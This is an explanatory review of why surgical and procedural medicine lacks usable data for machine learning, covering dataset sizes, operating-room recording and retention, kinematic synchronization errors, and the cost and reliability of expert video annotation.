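# Data scarcity as a barrier to learning-based AI in surgery and other procedural medicine

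## What data does a learning system need, and how much exists?

Machine learning produces a program from examples rather than from rules a programmer writes. A language model learns from text, an image classifier learns from labelled pictures, and both tend to improve with more examples. In medicine, machine learning has gone furthest in radiology, where every scan is already a digital file. Radiology accounts for more than three-quarters of the 1,400 or more AI algorithms that regulators have approved for medical use (Harsy, Wald and colleagues, *nnFoundation*, 2026).

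Surgery, endoscopy, catheter treatment and other procedural medicine consist of physical acts on a particular body, and most of those acts leave little data that a computer can learn from. Researchers who want software to follow an operation, or a robot to perform part of one, therefore have few examples to work with. Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2021), in *Surgical data science*, polled 77 participants before a 2019 workshop, and most agreed that the field's main obstacle was a lack of representative annotated data. According to *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026), a review by surgeons and engineers, developers still train surgical models on too few cases, often dozens, and the data collected during surgery are mostly camera views of the anatomy.

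### A complete record of one operation

A cholecystectomy, the removal of the gallbladder, shows how much there is to record. The surgeon usually works through a few small cuts and watches the inside of the abdomen on a screen. The gallbladder sits under the liver, drains through the cystic duct and receives blood from the cystic artery. The surgeon pulls the gallbladder's neck aside, opens the membrane over the duct and artery, and frees both. The surgeon then closes them with clips and cuts them, peels the gallbladder off the liver and takes it out.

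A complete record of a gallbladder removal would include video from the endoscope, the camera inside the abdomen. If a robot held the instruments, the record would also include kinematics, which are time-stamped measurements of how its arms and instruments moved, including each tip's position and direction and how far its jaws were open, taken many times a second. Contact forces would be needed because video may not show whether a grasper is holding the gallbladder safely or is about to tear it. The record would also cover what the assistant, nurse and anaesthetist did and said to one another. Scans and notes from before the operation would describe the patient's anatomy, including any inflammation or an artery in an unusual place. The record would end with the outcome, which might not be known for days if bile leaked or the patient returned with an infection. Everything recorded during the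 operation would have to be synchronized, because a force reading that lagged the video by half a second would be matched to the wrong moment of the cut.

Existing datasets contain only part of the data a learning system needs. Operating room staff base decisions partly on the feel of tissue, the sound of instruments against it and conversation, but Maier-Hein and colleagues observed that hospitals record almost none of these. Force is the clearest gap. *Open-H-Embodiment* (Nelson, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines 119 datasets into the largest open collection of medical robot recordings, but reports synchronised force in only one, which covers ultrasound scanning. The company Humynex Robotics has since released a small surgical example. *HumynexSurg-1* (Huang, Matlock and Reich, 2026) describes 35.6 minutes of liposuction on pig tissue, recorded with hand force, suction pressure, video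 and the surgeon's spoken commentary, but a validated force channel is only planned for the next round of recording.

### Systems that interpret and systems that operate

How much of this record a developer needs depends on what the system is for. Some systems interpret a procedure by turning video into a description, such as the current step, the instruments in view or a score for the surgeon's skill. Others carry out movements with a robot. The program that controls the robot, called a policy, turns what the robot senses into its next movements.

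For interpretation, developers need video and annotations, which are descriptions that a person or program adds to a recording. In *OmniRAS*, Borgioli, Getty and colleagues (2026) prepared both for robotic cholecystectomy. One set of annotations assigns stretches of video to eleven phases, from exposing the working area to retrieving the gallbladder. Another describes the action as a tool, a verb and a target, such as "clipper, clip, cystic duct", chosen from five tools, six verbs and twelve targets.

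Most of the video does not need annotations. Borgioli and colleagues first trained their models on about 2,650 hours of surgical video by hiding parts of each clip and making the model predict an abstract summary of what was missing. This is called self-supervised pretraining because the video itself supplies the right answer. Their phase annotations cover about 11 hours. Kinematics can help a system that interprets procedures, for example in judging skill, but many such systems work without them. A system meant to predict complications also needs data on outcomes.

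Video lacks the action labels that a policy needs, which give the movement command for each frame. Footage of a clip closing on the cystic duct shows the result of a movement, but the policy must produce the movement itself, including how many millimetres to advance, how many degrees to rotate and whether to close the jaws. Even labelled frames may not be enough for a whole operation on a patient. Nelson and colleagues point out that a single endoscopic image often leaves the next action unclear, because the choice also depends on what has already happened, the patient's history and the surgeon's preference.

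### From a surgeon's hands to a policy

The usual way to train a surgical policy is imitation learning, in which the policy learns to reproduce a person's recorded actions. The recordings come from teleoperation. A person at a console moves a pair of hand controls and the robot's instruments follow, while a computer stores the camera images and the robot's state and movements. One recording of a task is called a demonstration.

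*How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes the training as follows. The training program gives the model the images and the robot's state at one instant, and the model predicts the next action. The program compares that prediction with what the person did, adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the difference, and moves on to another instant. In the simplest version, training looks for the policy π that minimizes the average of ‖π(oₜ) − aₜ‖², where oₜ is what the robot sensed at moment t and aₜ is the recorded action. Without the action label aₜ, the program cannot compute this difference, so training cannot start.

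That formula does not measure whether the patient did well. The policy copies its demonstrators and has examples only of situations they encountered. A small error can take the robot to a position that no demonstrator visited, where its next prediction is likely to be worse. One remedy is to demonstrate mistakes and their correction. *ImitateCholec* (2026), a dataset on the clipping and cutting phase of cholecystectomy, includes recovery manoeuvres as well as clean executions.

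Action labels can be recorded by the robot or estimated later from video. To record them, laboratories often use the da Vinci Research Kit (dVRK), which gives them control of hardware from Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci robot and access to its kinematics. Nelson and colleagues warn that portions of the recorded kinematics are invalid because surgeons use a clutch to disconnect the hand controls while they move their hands to a more comfortable position. Ordinary surgical video has no movement record, so researchers have to estimate the movements from the images. *SurgVIL* (2026) uses both kinds of label. It combines images and kinematics recorded together on a teleoperated da Vinci with 1,200 short episodes from existing surgical videos, which have approximate labels estimated from the images.

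The setting of a demonstration affects what a policy can learn from it. A phantom is an artificial model of tissue or anatomy, such as the silicone pad on which many robots practise stitches. Ex vivo work uses tissue removed from a body, often a pig's organs. In vivo work takes place in a living body, where tissue bleeds and moves with breathing, so a policy trained only on phantoms has no examples of either.

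### How much surgical robots do by themselves

Researchers commonly grade surgical robots on an autonomy scale from 0 to 5. A level 0 robot has no autonomy, and a level 1 robot assists, for instance by guiding or limiting a movement, while the surgeon keeps continuous control. At level 2 the robot performs a defined task, such as a row of stitches, once the surgeon has started it. At level 3 it draws up a plan for the surgeon to approve, and at level 4 it makes decisions under a doctor's supervision. At level 5 it performs a whole operation without a human operator.

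Surgical robots in clinical use remain almost entirely under a surgeon's direct control, and Nelson and colleagues place them at level 1. A policy that clipped the cystic duct by itself on the surgeon's instruction would be level 2. Because a surgeon at a console is already teleoperating the robot, every robotic operation could serve as a training demonstration if someone saves the kinematics together with the video.

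### The recordings that exist

Researchers have access to few such recordings. JIGSAWS, which was the standard public benchmark for more than a decade, contains about three hours of practice tasks on a da Vinci surgical robot. The table gives the figures that Nelson and colleagues report for datasets that pair surgical video with kinematics.

| Dataset | Hours | Demonstrations | Robot platforms | Content |
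|---|---|---|---|---|
| JIGSAWS | about 3 | 103 | 1 | Bench-top practice tasks |
| SutureBot | about 6 | 1,890 | 1 | Suturing on a phantom |
| Expanded CRCD | about 7 | 80 | 1 | Mock cholecystectomy |
| ImitateCholec | about 20 | about 18,000 | 1 | Clipping and cutting in ex vivo pig cholecystectomies |
| Open-H-Embodiment | 780 | 125,815 | 20 | Many procedures and practice tasks |

Open-H-Embodiment, in the last row, is so much larger because it pools data from more than 50 institutions. Over three-fifths of its hours are human operations performed with one company's robot. The dataset is 39 times the size of ImitateCholec, which Nelson and colleagues describe as the largest public dataset from a single type of surgical robot.

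Surgical video without kinematics is more plentiful, though by less than one might expect. *SurgMotion* (Wu, Holm and colleagues, 2026) gathered 3,658 hours from 50 sources, nearly five times the length of Open-H-Embodiment. More than three-quarters of that is neurosurgery. Cholecystectomy, the operation most used in this research, makes up 78 hours, less than half of what Open-H-Embodiment has with kinematics. *SurgAtlas* (2026) gathered 2,391 hours from public YouTube videos, including 6,182 videos of open surgery, in which the surgeon works through a large incision. Adding such totals would overstate the supply because these collections often include the same public datasets.

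Medical image collections are large by comparison. Harsy and colleagues trained on 2.1 million three-dimensional CT, MRI and PET images from 125 sources. In pathology, the largest training collections exceed five million digitised slides. Text collections are far larger. The biggest language models train on tens of trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and Potter cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text exist. He finds no equivalent public stock of data for robots of any kind. The roboticist Ken Goldberg has called the difference a 100,000-year data gap.

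The fairest comparison is with robots outside medicine, which also need action labels. DROID, a widely used open dataset of a robot arm working in 86 everyday environments, contains about 500 hours, according to the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026). The largest open teleoperation dataset in mid-2026 was ABC-130K. Its paper, *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026), reports 3,500 hours across 195 tasks. By this measure surgery no longer looks so far behind, because Open-H-Embodiment is longer than DROID and more than a fifth the length of ABC-130K.

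Companies have moved well past those figures, largely by recording people instead of robots. Xiaomi (2026) pretrained a robot model on 100,000 hours of manipulation collected without a robot, in homes, businesses, industrial sites and outdoor spaces. It also collected more than 7,200 hours on real robots. The robotics company Generalist trained *GEN-1*, released in April 2026, on more than half a million hours of data from wearable devices on people, over 600 times the length of Open-H-Embodiment. The model then needed about one hour of robot data to reach success rates of around 99% on tasks such as folding boxes. These results weaken the assumption that a capable policy needs a huge teleoperation dataset. They do not show that the same approach works on tissue, and no surgical dataset of comparable size exists to test this.

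### Why the units do not convert

Amounts of data given in hours, images and words can't be directly compared. A model can be trained to predict each successive token in a text, so one page provides hundreds of training examples with the correct answers already in the text. A CT image is a stack of slices through part of one patient, and a single patient may account for several stacks. An hour of video at 25 frames a second contains 90,000 images, but neighbouring frames barely differ, and all 90,000 may show the same liver. Wu and colleagues gave extra weight in training to the moving parts of the picture because clinically important changes tend to occur around the instruments.

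Surgical video collections are hard to compare even with one another. *Scaling Video Pretraining for Surgical Foundation Models* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares its own collection with seven others, whose sizes are reported in images, frames, clips, videos or hours. Its collection has 10,535 videos and 214.5 million frames, or about 20,000 frames per video. SurgVISTA, one of the others, has about 1,000 frames per video. The difference could come from longer recordings or from keeping more frames per second. The 214.5 million frames would amount to about 2,400 hours of video at 25 frames per second, or almost 60,000 hours at one frame per second.

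A count of videos can be just as misleading. Wu and colleagues' collection includes 30,000 colonoscopy videos totaling 45 hours, or about five seconds each on average, while its 121 cholecystectomy videos total 78 hours.

The usefulness of robot data depends on its content as well as the number of hours recorded. Nelson and colleagues describe a test in which general-purpose robot models trained on far more data did worse at suturing than a smaller model trained only on SutureBot's six hours of recordings.

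Demonstration counts have the same weakness. The 18,000 demonstrations in *ImitateCholec* last four seconds on average, while the 80 in Expanded CRCD last about five minutes. All 18,000 come from 34 pig cholecystectomies. The number of procedures may be more informative than the number of demonstrations if a policy has to work on new patients, because the five-hundredth demonstration on one gallbladder adds little information about a patient whose duct runs elsewhere.

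## Why is so little of an operation recorded usably?

An operation is meant to change something in the patient's body, and any images are a by-product. A CT scan, by contrast, is done to produce images, which the hospital files in the patient's record with a radiologist's report. In keyhole surgery, the endoscope gives the surgeon a view to work by, which has served its purpose once the surgeon has seen it. Unless someone saves the video, the main account of the operation is a note that the surgeon writes afterwards, which can be incomplete. *Evolution of the digital operating room* (Cheikh Youssef, Haram and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2011 comparison of notes and videos from gallbladder removals, in which many notes left out steps of the procedure.

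### How much hospitals record and keep

The first national figures on routine surgical video recording in England and Wales date from 2023. Yiu, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Adoption of routine surgical video recording*, sent freedom of information requests to all 144 National Health Service (NHS) bodies that run acute hospitals there, and 140 replied. Only 22, or 16%, routinely recorded operations. Seventeen gave an estimate above zero for the share of their senior surgeons who did so, and the median of those estimates was 20%. The true figures may be higher, because some surgeons say they record every case while their hospitals report otherwise.

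A lack of equipment does not explain most of the shortfall in recording. Of the 140 bodies, 65 had software for recording, storing or editing surgical video, but only about a third as many recorded operations routinely. Some bodies told Yiu and colleagues that staff recorded only the occasional case of particular interest.

Surgeons themselves report more recording. *Current perspectives on video and audio recording inside the surgical operating room* (van de Graaf, Eryigit and Lange, 2020) surveyed 679 Dutch surgeons, urologists, gynaecologists and trainees. Of these, 64% said their department routinely recorded endoscopic procedures, but only 3% said the same of open surgery. Just over a quarter of those invited replied, and people who record may have been more likely to reply. The review *Computer vision in surgery* cites another survey, in which members of a large surgical society recorded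 fewer than 40% of their cases but wanted to record up to 80%.

Hospitals also delete much of what they record. Most of the Dutch respondents did not know how long their hospital kept surgical video, but of the 256 who did, half said 90 days or less. In England and Wales, 54 of the 140 NHS bodies set a time limit, and many described hard drives that automatically recorded over old operations when full. National guidance there requires hospitals to keep adult health records, including video, for eight years. More generally, according to *Surgical Video Data* (2024), it is still unclear whether surgical video belongs in the medical record.

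Keeping every recording would be expensive. Eckhoff, Rosman and colleagues (2023) polled 48 surgeons, engineers and company representatives for *SAGES consensus recommendations on surgical video data use, structure, and exploration*, and about four-fifths agreed that hospitals should record every operation. But they also name storage capacity as a major practical limit, and warn that a strict rule to record and keep everything could discourage poorer hospitals from collecting any video, which would leave datasets dominated by well-funded centres.

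### What the recordings leave out

In open surgery there is often no camera. About a quarter of the Dutch respondents worked somewhere with an external camera aimed at the wound, for instance on the operating lamp, but the surgeon's head and body often block the view. A camera on the surgeon's head avoids that problem, but existing software analyses its footage poorly. *EgoSurgHands* (2026) tested hand-tracking programs on first-person recordings of people practising open surgery on synthetic pads. MediaPipe Hands, a widely used detector, found a hand in only 24.1% of the test samples. Among programs not trained on these recordings, the best misplaced the joints of the hand by 15 mm on average, even after correction for the hand's overall position, angle and size.

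Keyhole surgery always uses a camera, but it shows only the inside of the body. Hospitals do not routinely film the rest of the room, although South Korea has passed a law requiring cameras in operating rooms. The videos that surgeons publish are often incomplete. *Beyond surgical showcase* examined 39 YouTube videos of a robotic operation to remove part of the rectum. The operation normally takes hours, but the median video length was under 11 minutes. Nineteen videos were highlights, and another 13 showed only part of the operation.

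Surgical robots log their movements (kinematics) in every operation, but researchers usually can't get the data. Yiu and colleagues note that the robots send these logs to the manufacturer, while the surgeon and the hospital do not automatically receive all of the data. Many clinical robots also have no open connection that lets another computer read the movements during the operation. Manufacturers have commercial reasons for restricting access, but researchers first face a technical obstacle, because the video and the movement data come from separate systems and the one that records movement is closed.

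Most surgical robots have no sensor that measures how hard the tip of an instrument presses, so there is no force data to release. Such a sensor would have to fit through a cut about a centimetre wide and survive sterilisation, moisture and the electric current that surgeons use to cut and seal tissue.

The patient's outcome is usually recorded somewhere, but not with the video. The video may be on a drive in the operating department while complications and readmissions go into the patient's notes, sometimes at another hospital. A hospital that deletes video after 90 days will no longer have it if a cancer returns two years later. Moving information from planning to surgery can be just as hard. Health Data Management's *Zimmer Biomet wants what happens after knee surgery to shape the next* (2026) describes a surgeon who still carries some measurements into the operating room on paper.

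Researchers have occasionally linked these records. Cheikh Youssef and colleagues describe a project that used a special recorder to collect movement data from da Vinci robots during prostate operations. A model used measures of the surgeon's performance to predict with 88.5% accuracy how long patients would stay in hospital.

### How a timing error spoils the action labels

How closely the streams must be synchronized depends on their use. Eckhoff and colleagues suggest that matching a patient's vital signs to the drugs given may need accuracy only to the second, while matching robot movements to video may need it to the millisecond.

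Suppose a surgeon moves a robotic clip applier towards the cystic duct at 20 mm per second, reaches the duct after one second, stops and closes the jaws. The robot's log is accurate, but the time stamp on every video frame is 100 milliseconds late. A program that matches frames to movements by time stamp will pair each movement with a frame captured 100 milliseconds earlier. While the tip is moving, that frame shows it 2 mm behind its logged position.

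| Time stamp | True distance to the duct | Recorded action | Distance in the matched frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 s | 4 mm | Advance | 6 mm |
| 0.9 s | 2 mm | Advance | 4 mm |
| 1.0 s | 0 mm | Stop and close | 2 mm |
| 1.1 s | 0 mm | Keep closing | 0 mm |

A policy trained on these pairs learns to close the jaws while the duct is still 2 mm away. Because the duct is only a few millimetres wide, the clip could close across part of it or miss it.

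If researchers know that the delay is a constant 100 milliseconds, they can correct it by shifting the whole recording by that amount. A varying delay is harder to correct. If only half the recordings have the delay, frames that show the tip 2 mm away will have the label "advance at 20 mm per second" in one half and "stop" in the other. A model trained to minimize squared error will predict the average for those frames, 10 mm per second, which is not what the surgeon did in either half.

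Delays approaching this size are normal. *ARTS* (Ge, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that a research robot had a delay of 68 milliseconds between the endoscope's view and the surgeon's monitor, and another 58 between a movement of the hand and the matching movement of the arm. If the hand moved at 20 mm per second, the arm would be more than a millimetre behind it. Researchers therefore have to decide whether the action label is what the hand commanded or what the arm did. The dVRK's recording software does not synchronize its streams as it records. Its *Data Collection* documentation describes a later step that aligns them using time stamps and an estimated delay for each source, so the accuracy of the alignment depends on those estimates.

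### Attempts to collect better recordings

*SurgSync* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a recording system for the dVRK. It saves video from a two-lens endoscope and a side camera, the commanded and measured positions of the robot's arms, and a signal that shows whether an instrument is touching tissue. Users can choose a recorder that matches the streams during the procedure and discards samples that differ by more than a set tolerance, or one that saves everything for matching afterwards.

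At Johns Hopkins University, where the tolerance was 10 milliseconds, the average mismatch was 6.4 milliseconds with the first recorder and 1.4 with the second. A second laboratory, whose computer was under a heavier load, had to allow 100 milliseconds, the same as the error in the table. Synchronizing also reduced the number of usable images. The endoscope delivered 60 frames a second, but the first recorder saved about four matched sets a second and the second saved ten. SurgSync time-stamps each frame when it reaches the computer, so the mismatch figures, which compare these stamps, exclude any delay inside the endoscope's electronics.

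Thirteen people, four of them surgeons, made 214 recordings with the system. They stitched, dissected, handled tissue and moved pegs, mostly on chicken, beef and pork tissue. Zhou and colleagues then trained a model on some of the recordings to score surgical skill. The correlation between the model's ranking of the performances and a human grader's was about 0.80 for suturing and 0.77 for knot tying, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

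The touch signal was less reliable. The sensor detects contact, but not force, from the electrical change when a metal instrument meets tissue. In one recording of each task, Zhou and colleagues found the signal correct 99.1% of the time for handling tissue, 74.3% for dissection and 45.2% for suturing. Some errors came from short circuits when two instruments held the same needle. The team corrected the labels by hand.

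SurgSync works with one family of robots. Mazza, Rodriguez and Speidel (2026), in *Sensorium*, wrote software that records from any robot or sensor that can send its data through ROS, a common framework for robot software. The operator can check whether each sensor is working before recording starts and review the recording as soon as it ends. These checks matter in animal experiments, which need ethical approval and are hard to repeat.

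Mazza and colleagues used Sensorium to make 1,516 recordings totalling just over 13 hours. At least 284 of them, totalling about 2 hours 40 minutes, came from operations on living pigs. Policies were attempting tasks by themselves for about two-fifths of the total time, so there are fewer hours of human demonstrations than the total suggests. About 3 hours 20 minutes of the recordings include force measurements, mostly from a robot grasping and pulling back bowel. In each group of recordings, 95% of the robot's time stamps were within 18 milliseconds of the matching frame. The team has used the data to train policies, as well as models that estimate force from video.

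Both projects require a laboratory to have a suitable robot. The dVRK runs on retired da Vinci hardware that laboratories cannot buy, so access depends on donations. To remove that dependence, Ge and colleagues designed ARTS, which combines three industrial robot arms with da Vinci instruments and a stereo endoscope. All of its parts can be bought, for a total of $137,320. The cameras record the time of each exposure, which avoids much of the hidden delay in SurgSync's time stamps. ARTS also logs when the surgeon switches on the current for cutting or sealing tissue. Three experts and three novices used it to move pegs in a training box, and one expert stitched a practice pad. These trials showed that people could operate the robot, but did not produce a large dataset or involve living tissue.

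*dARt Vinci* (Liu, Ku and colleagues, 2025) collects demonstrations without a robot, using augmented reality to track a person's hands while a physics simulation reproduces the task. Users produced data 41% faster on average than with a real robot, and the files were more than 400 times smaller despite holding twice as many samples per second. The tasks were basic exercises from da Vinci training. Any forces in such data come from the simulation, so the method makes demonstrations easier to collect but does not supply the missing measurements from real tissue.

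### What hospitals still lose

In the laboratory, researchers can now record a robot's movements and match them to video within a few hundredths of a second. They also have force data for a few tasks. But none of these four projects recorded human patients, and SurgSync, Sensorium and ARTS all need equipment that lets outside software read its data. A hospital whose commercial robot doesn't allow this could install Sensorium and still have no movement data to record.

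*MiDAS* (2026) works around the closed connection by using magnetic trackers, depth-sensing cameras and foot-pedal sensors, all outside the robot's electronics and synchronized with the video. Mazza and colleagues point out that the resulting data approximate the robot's kinematics, so they don't fully replace the manufacturer's log. A hospital would also have to install and maintain the sensors in a working operating room.

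Hospital projects have concentrated on saving the video. *Implementing an AI-powered endoscopic surgery video recording system in a large hospital* (2025) reports on one such system in four surgical centres. *Appendix300* describes videos of 325 appendix removals, collected with clinical information about the patients at five German hospitals between June 2023 and September 2024. The hospitals used their existing recording equipment, and the researchers excluded corrupted files and recordings too incomplete to show the appendix properly. These were ordinary keyhole operations, so no robot logged how the instruments moved.

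## Why is surgical video costly to label?

Video saved from an endoscope has no labels identifying what it shows. Developers can pretrain a model on unlabelled video, but to teach it to recognise a structure such as the cystic duct, and to test whether it can, they need someone who knows the anatomy to mark that structure in the video.

### From phases to judgements

Annotations range from a few time stamps per operation to an outline around every object in every frame.

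| Level | What the annotator records | Example from a cholecystectomy |
|---|---|---|
| Phase | Start and end of a broad stage | Clipping and cutting the duct and artery |
| Step | Start and end of a smaller goal within a phase | Exposing the cystic duct |
| Gesture | One kind of movement | Spreading tissue with the tips of an instrument |
| Triplet | Instrument, action and target | "Grasper, retract, gallbladder" |
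| Pixel outline | The exact area of an object in a frame | The edge of the cystic duct |
| Judgement | Whether the surgeon met a clinical standard | Whether the surgeon reached the critical view of safety |

*Decoding surgical skill* used a scheme of 14 gesture types within seven phases of cholecystectomy. Two senior surgeons labelled the video and a third settled disputes.

The critical view of safety is a check that surgeons should make before they clip anything. *Are YouTube Videos a Reliable Training Method for Safe Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy?* lists its three requirements. The surgeon must clear the fat and fibrous tissue from the triangle between the cystic duct, the liver and the liver's main duct, see exactly two tubes entering the gallbladder, and free the lower third of the gallbladder from the liver. An assessor scores each requirement from 0 to 2, and a total of 5 or 6 means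 the surgeon can safely clip.

Surgeons need this check because the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the bowel, can look like the cystic duct. *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (Mascagni, Sharan and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 252 bile duct injuries, 97% of which happened mainly because the surgeon mistook one duct for the other. It also cites video audits in which surgeons reached the critical view in only 9% to 16% of operations.

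### What an hour of video costs

At one minute a frame, outlining all 90,000 frames in an hour of video would take 1,500 hours. Labelling only one frame per second would still take 60 hours.

Outlining anatomy in a single frame of surgical video can take an expert two minutes or more. In *Real-time near infrared artificial intelligence using scalable non-expert crowdsourcing in colorectal surgery*, experts spent an average of 120 seconds per frame outlining just the bowel and the abdominal wall. In *Artificial intelligence-supported segmentation of cardiac anatomy in open-heart surgery videos* (Stenmark, Önerud and colleagues, 2026), a surgeon took 25 minutes and 28 seconds to trace heart structures by hand in nine frames, or nearly three minutes per frame. At these speeds, labeling every frame of an hour-long video would take about 3,000 hours for the bowel and abdominal wall. For the heart,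 it would take more than 4,000 hours, or over two years of full-time work. Labeling only one frame per second would take about 120 hours and more than 160 hours, respectively.

Researchers therefore outline instruments in only a small sample of frames. *Pixel-Wise Recognition for Holistic Surgical Scene Understanding* (2024) describes a dataset with instrument outlines every 35 seconds, or about 100 frames per hour of video. *Heidelberg Colorectal Data Set for Surgical Data Science* (2020) uses one frame per minute from 30 operations, plus extra frames around changes of surgical phase in seven of them, for a total of more than 10,000 frames.

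Checking the labels adds to the cost. *Real-time anatomy recognition in laparoscopic liver resection using video segmentation AI model* used eight liver surgeons to label 19,402 frames. Four drew the outlines, two checked them and two senior surgeons audited the result.

Labels that mark only when events happen take far less work. *A Standardized Temporal Segmentation Framework and Annotation Resource Library in Robotic Surgery* reports that annotators have used its guides on 13,465 operations, totaling more than 15,000 hours of video. In *Less is More* (2022), marking a single moment in each phase took surgeons on average 26% of the time needed to mark its exact start and end.

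### Why operative notes do not supply the labels

Radiologists write a report on almost every scan. A program can search the report for a finding, such as a collapsed lung, and attach it to the image as a label. The label may not give the finding's exact position, and the program can misread the text, but doctors do no extra work. Researchers have labelled large public collections of chest X-rays this way.

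An operative note covers an hour or more of video and rarely gives the minute at which anything happened. If the note mentions a clip on the cystic duct, someone still has to find the moment in the video when it was placed. Notes can also leave out steps that an annotator needs. *A comparison between real-time intraoperative voice dictation and the operative report* examined 79 gallbladder removals at Dutch hospitals. Every note adequately described cutting the cystic duct, but only 32.5% adequately described freeing the duct and artery all the way round, a step that matters more for the critical view of safety.

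When surgeons dictated during the operation, 61% of the recordings covered the dissection and 77.9% covered the cutting of the duct. Software could also match the dictated words to the video by time. Ordinary notes are also likely to cover complications poorly. Maier-Hein and colleagues warn that surgeons may systematically underreport problems, and that reports of the same procedure can be similar in length even when the operations took very different amounts of time.

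Narrated teaching videos are the closest surgical equivalent to the radiologist's report. *SurgAtlas* used speech recognition to transcribe about 9,360 narrated videos, and a language model to rewrite each relevant sentence as a description of the part of the video where the surgeon said it. Labels for other videos came from on-screen captions. Language models then wrote 400,000 question-and-answer pairs from the descriptions. Two surgical residents reviewed 2,960 of these pairs, and both accepted 97.6%. That is encouraging, but recognising a plausible answer is easier than producing a correct label. Narrators also focus on teaching points and pass over routine steps, and most operations have no narrator.

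### How far experts disagree

Even surgeons don't always agree on labels. In *Artificial intelligence for phase recognition in complex laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, 13 trained surgeons marked phases, with two surgeons on each video. In 77 of 448 videos, the two agreed on less than 80% of the frames, and the researchers left those videos out of the main dataset. This made the remaining labels more consistent, but it may have removed some of the harder operations.

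For outlines, researchers usually measure agreement with the Dice score, which is twice the area that two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas. A score of 1 means the outlines are identical, and 0 means they don't overlap. In *ATLAS*, de Jong, Jaspers and colleagues (2026) had a second person label their whole test set of operations in the abdomen and chest, and the two annotators' average Dice score was 0.85. The team thinks most of the disagreement is over tissue without a clear edge, such as fat.

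Large organs are easier to outline, and people without medical knowledge can be trained to do it. In *Automatic Kidney Image Segmentation During Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy*, Margue, Chandelon and colleagues (2026) required annotators to score at least 90% on kidney exercises before starting. Junior urologists then reached a median Dice score of 0.95 against an expert's outlines, and people with no anatomical expertise reached 0.91. Many outlines were still poor, with each annotator scoring 0.8 or less on 16% to 30% of the images. In the bowel study, crowd workers scored 0.86 for bowel and 0.79 for the abdominal wall against experts' outlines, and saved an estimated 902 hours of expert time.

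Annotators agree less on judgements, which also need the most expertise. *Surgical quality assessment of critical view of safety* compared surgeons' and residents' scores for 283 gallbladder removals. Their agreement was 0.632 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and only 0.508 on whether the surgeon had cleared the hepatocystic triangle.

Labelling projects usually try to keep annotators consistent through written rules and training. For *Cholec80-CVS*, two surgeons who had performed about 700 and 470 cholecystectomies met weekly with two residents before labelling began, and the group added its own rules to the published criteria for the critical view of safety. The American surgical society SAGES went further for a competition on the critical view, which used 1,000 videos from 54 institutions. *MOSaiC* (2023) describes the society's "annotation school", in which annotators had to pass agreement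 tests before they could label alone.

Raters still disagreed on many videos. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) reports that 495 of the competition's training videos counted as insufficient, meaning the surgeon had not reached the critical view. In 135 of them (27%), one of the three raters had judged the view sufficient.

These disputed videos matter for a system that tells a surgeon it is safe to clip. When the confidence threshold was set by a standard method, models confirmed the view in disputed videos about twice as often as the threshold was meant to allow, and the more accurate models tended to do worse. A single agreed label per video would have hidden this problem, so developers may need to pay for several opinions on each video and keep them all.

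### Software that does part of the labelling

Tracking software has most clearly reduced the time it takes to outline objects. A person marks an object in one frame, the software follows it through the clip, and the person corrects the errors. Stenmark and colleagues adapted SAM 2, a general program for outlining and tracking objects. In their timing test, a single surgeon used it to label 391 frames in about 12 minutes. Matching the quality of hand tracing would have taken an estimated 3.8 seconds a frame, which is about 40 times faster than tracing by hand.

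The team labelled its full dataset of 27,461 frames in about 30 hours. At the hand-tracing speed, this would have taken more than 1,200 hours. At four seconds a frame, labelling the 90,000 frames in an hour of video would take 100 hours. But the timing test involved one surgeon and one clip, and the dataset covers three large heart structures in stretches of video where they were clearly visible. Blood, smoke and smaller anatomy would require more corrections.

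de Jong and colleagues measured how quickly a tracker goes wrong across more varied anatomy. Their dataset has 121,018 labelled frames in 502 short clips from 100 videos of 14 procedures. Starting from a hand-drawn first frame, an off-the-shelf tracker had fallen to a Dice score of 0.77 by the end of a clip. Training it on a quarter of the team's labelled data raised that to about 0.85, and more data added almost nothing. This equals the agreement between the two human annotators, but the comparison flatters the tracker because the reference outlines were themselves corrected tracker output.

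The same team tested how many frames of each clip a model needs for training.

| Labelled frames used from each clip | Dice score on new videos |
|---|---|
| First five frames | Close to 0 |
| 10% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.65 |
| 40% or more | 0.66 to 0.70 |

Neighbouring frames are so alike that most of the labelling beyond 40% was wasted. de Jong and colleagues conclude that annotators should label more clips and fewer frames in each. That is plausible, but the experiment varied only the number of frames and did not compare labelling more clips with labelling more frames per clip for the same amount of work. The failure with five frames is also hard to interpret because the team appears to have kept the number of passes through the data fixed, so that model would have had far fewer training updates as well as fewer labels.

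The finished model can reduce labelling for other datasets. On another cholecystectomy dataset, with eight broad classes such as liver and instrument, it scored 0.83 without further training, the same as a model trained on that dataset. On its own test set it averaged 0.70, scoring 0.89 for the liver and 0.86 for the gallbladder but doing worst on thin structures, with 0.35 for arteries and 0.33 for bile ducts. The team also merged the cystic duct and the common bile duct into one class for training, so the model's outlines don't distinguish the two ducts that surgeons confuse in most bile duct injuries. A person would still have to label them.

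Another approach takes labels from equipment that already tracks the operation. *Automatic Annotations by Augmented Reality‐Enabled Laparoscopic Surgery* (Winkler, Heiliger and colleagues, 2025) recorded 18 operations on pigs with a system that overlays organs from a CT scan on the surgeon's screen. The data behind the overlay can label the video, including instruments outside the camera's view. However, the overlay was off by 8.2 mm, which is more than the width of a typical cystic duct. The method also needs a tracking system in the operating room and a radiologist to outline the CT scan.

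### Whether general models can label surgical images

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. If general-purpose models of this kind could label surgical video accurately enough, developers could skip much of the human work.

In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Surgical Data*, Mayer, Rädsch and colleagues (2025) asked leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, simple questions such as how many instruments were in view. The models did about as well on surgical images as on everyday ones, though worse than people on both. They barely beat chance when judging whether an image met the criteria for the critical view of safety. Models adapted to medicine did worse than general models of the same size, perhaps because their training data contained little surgery.

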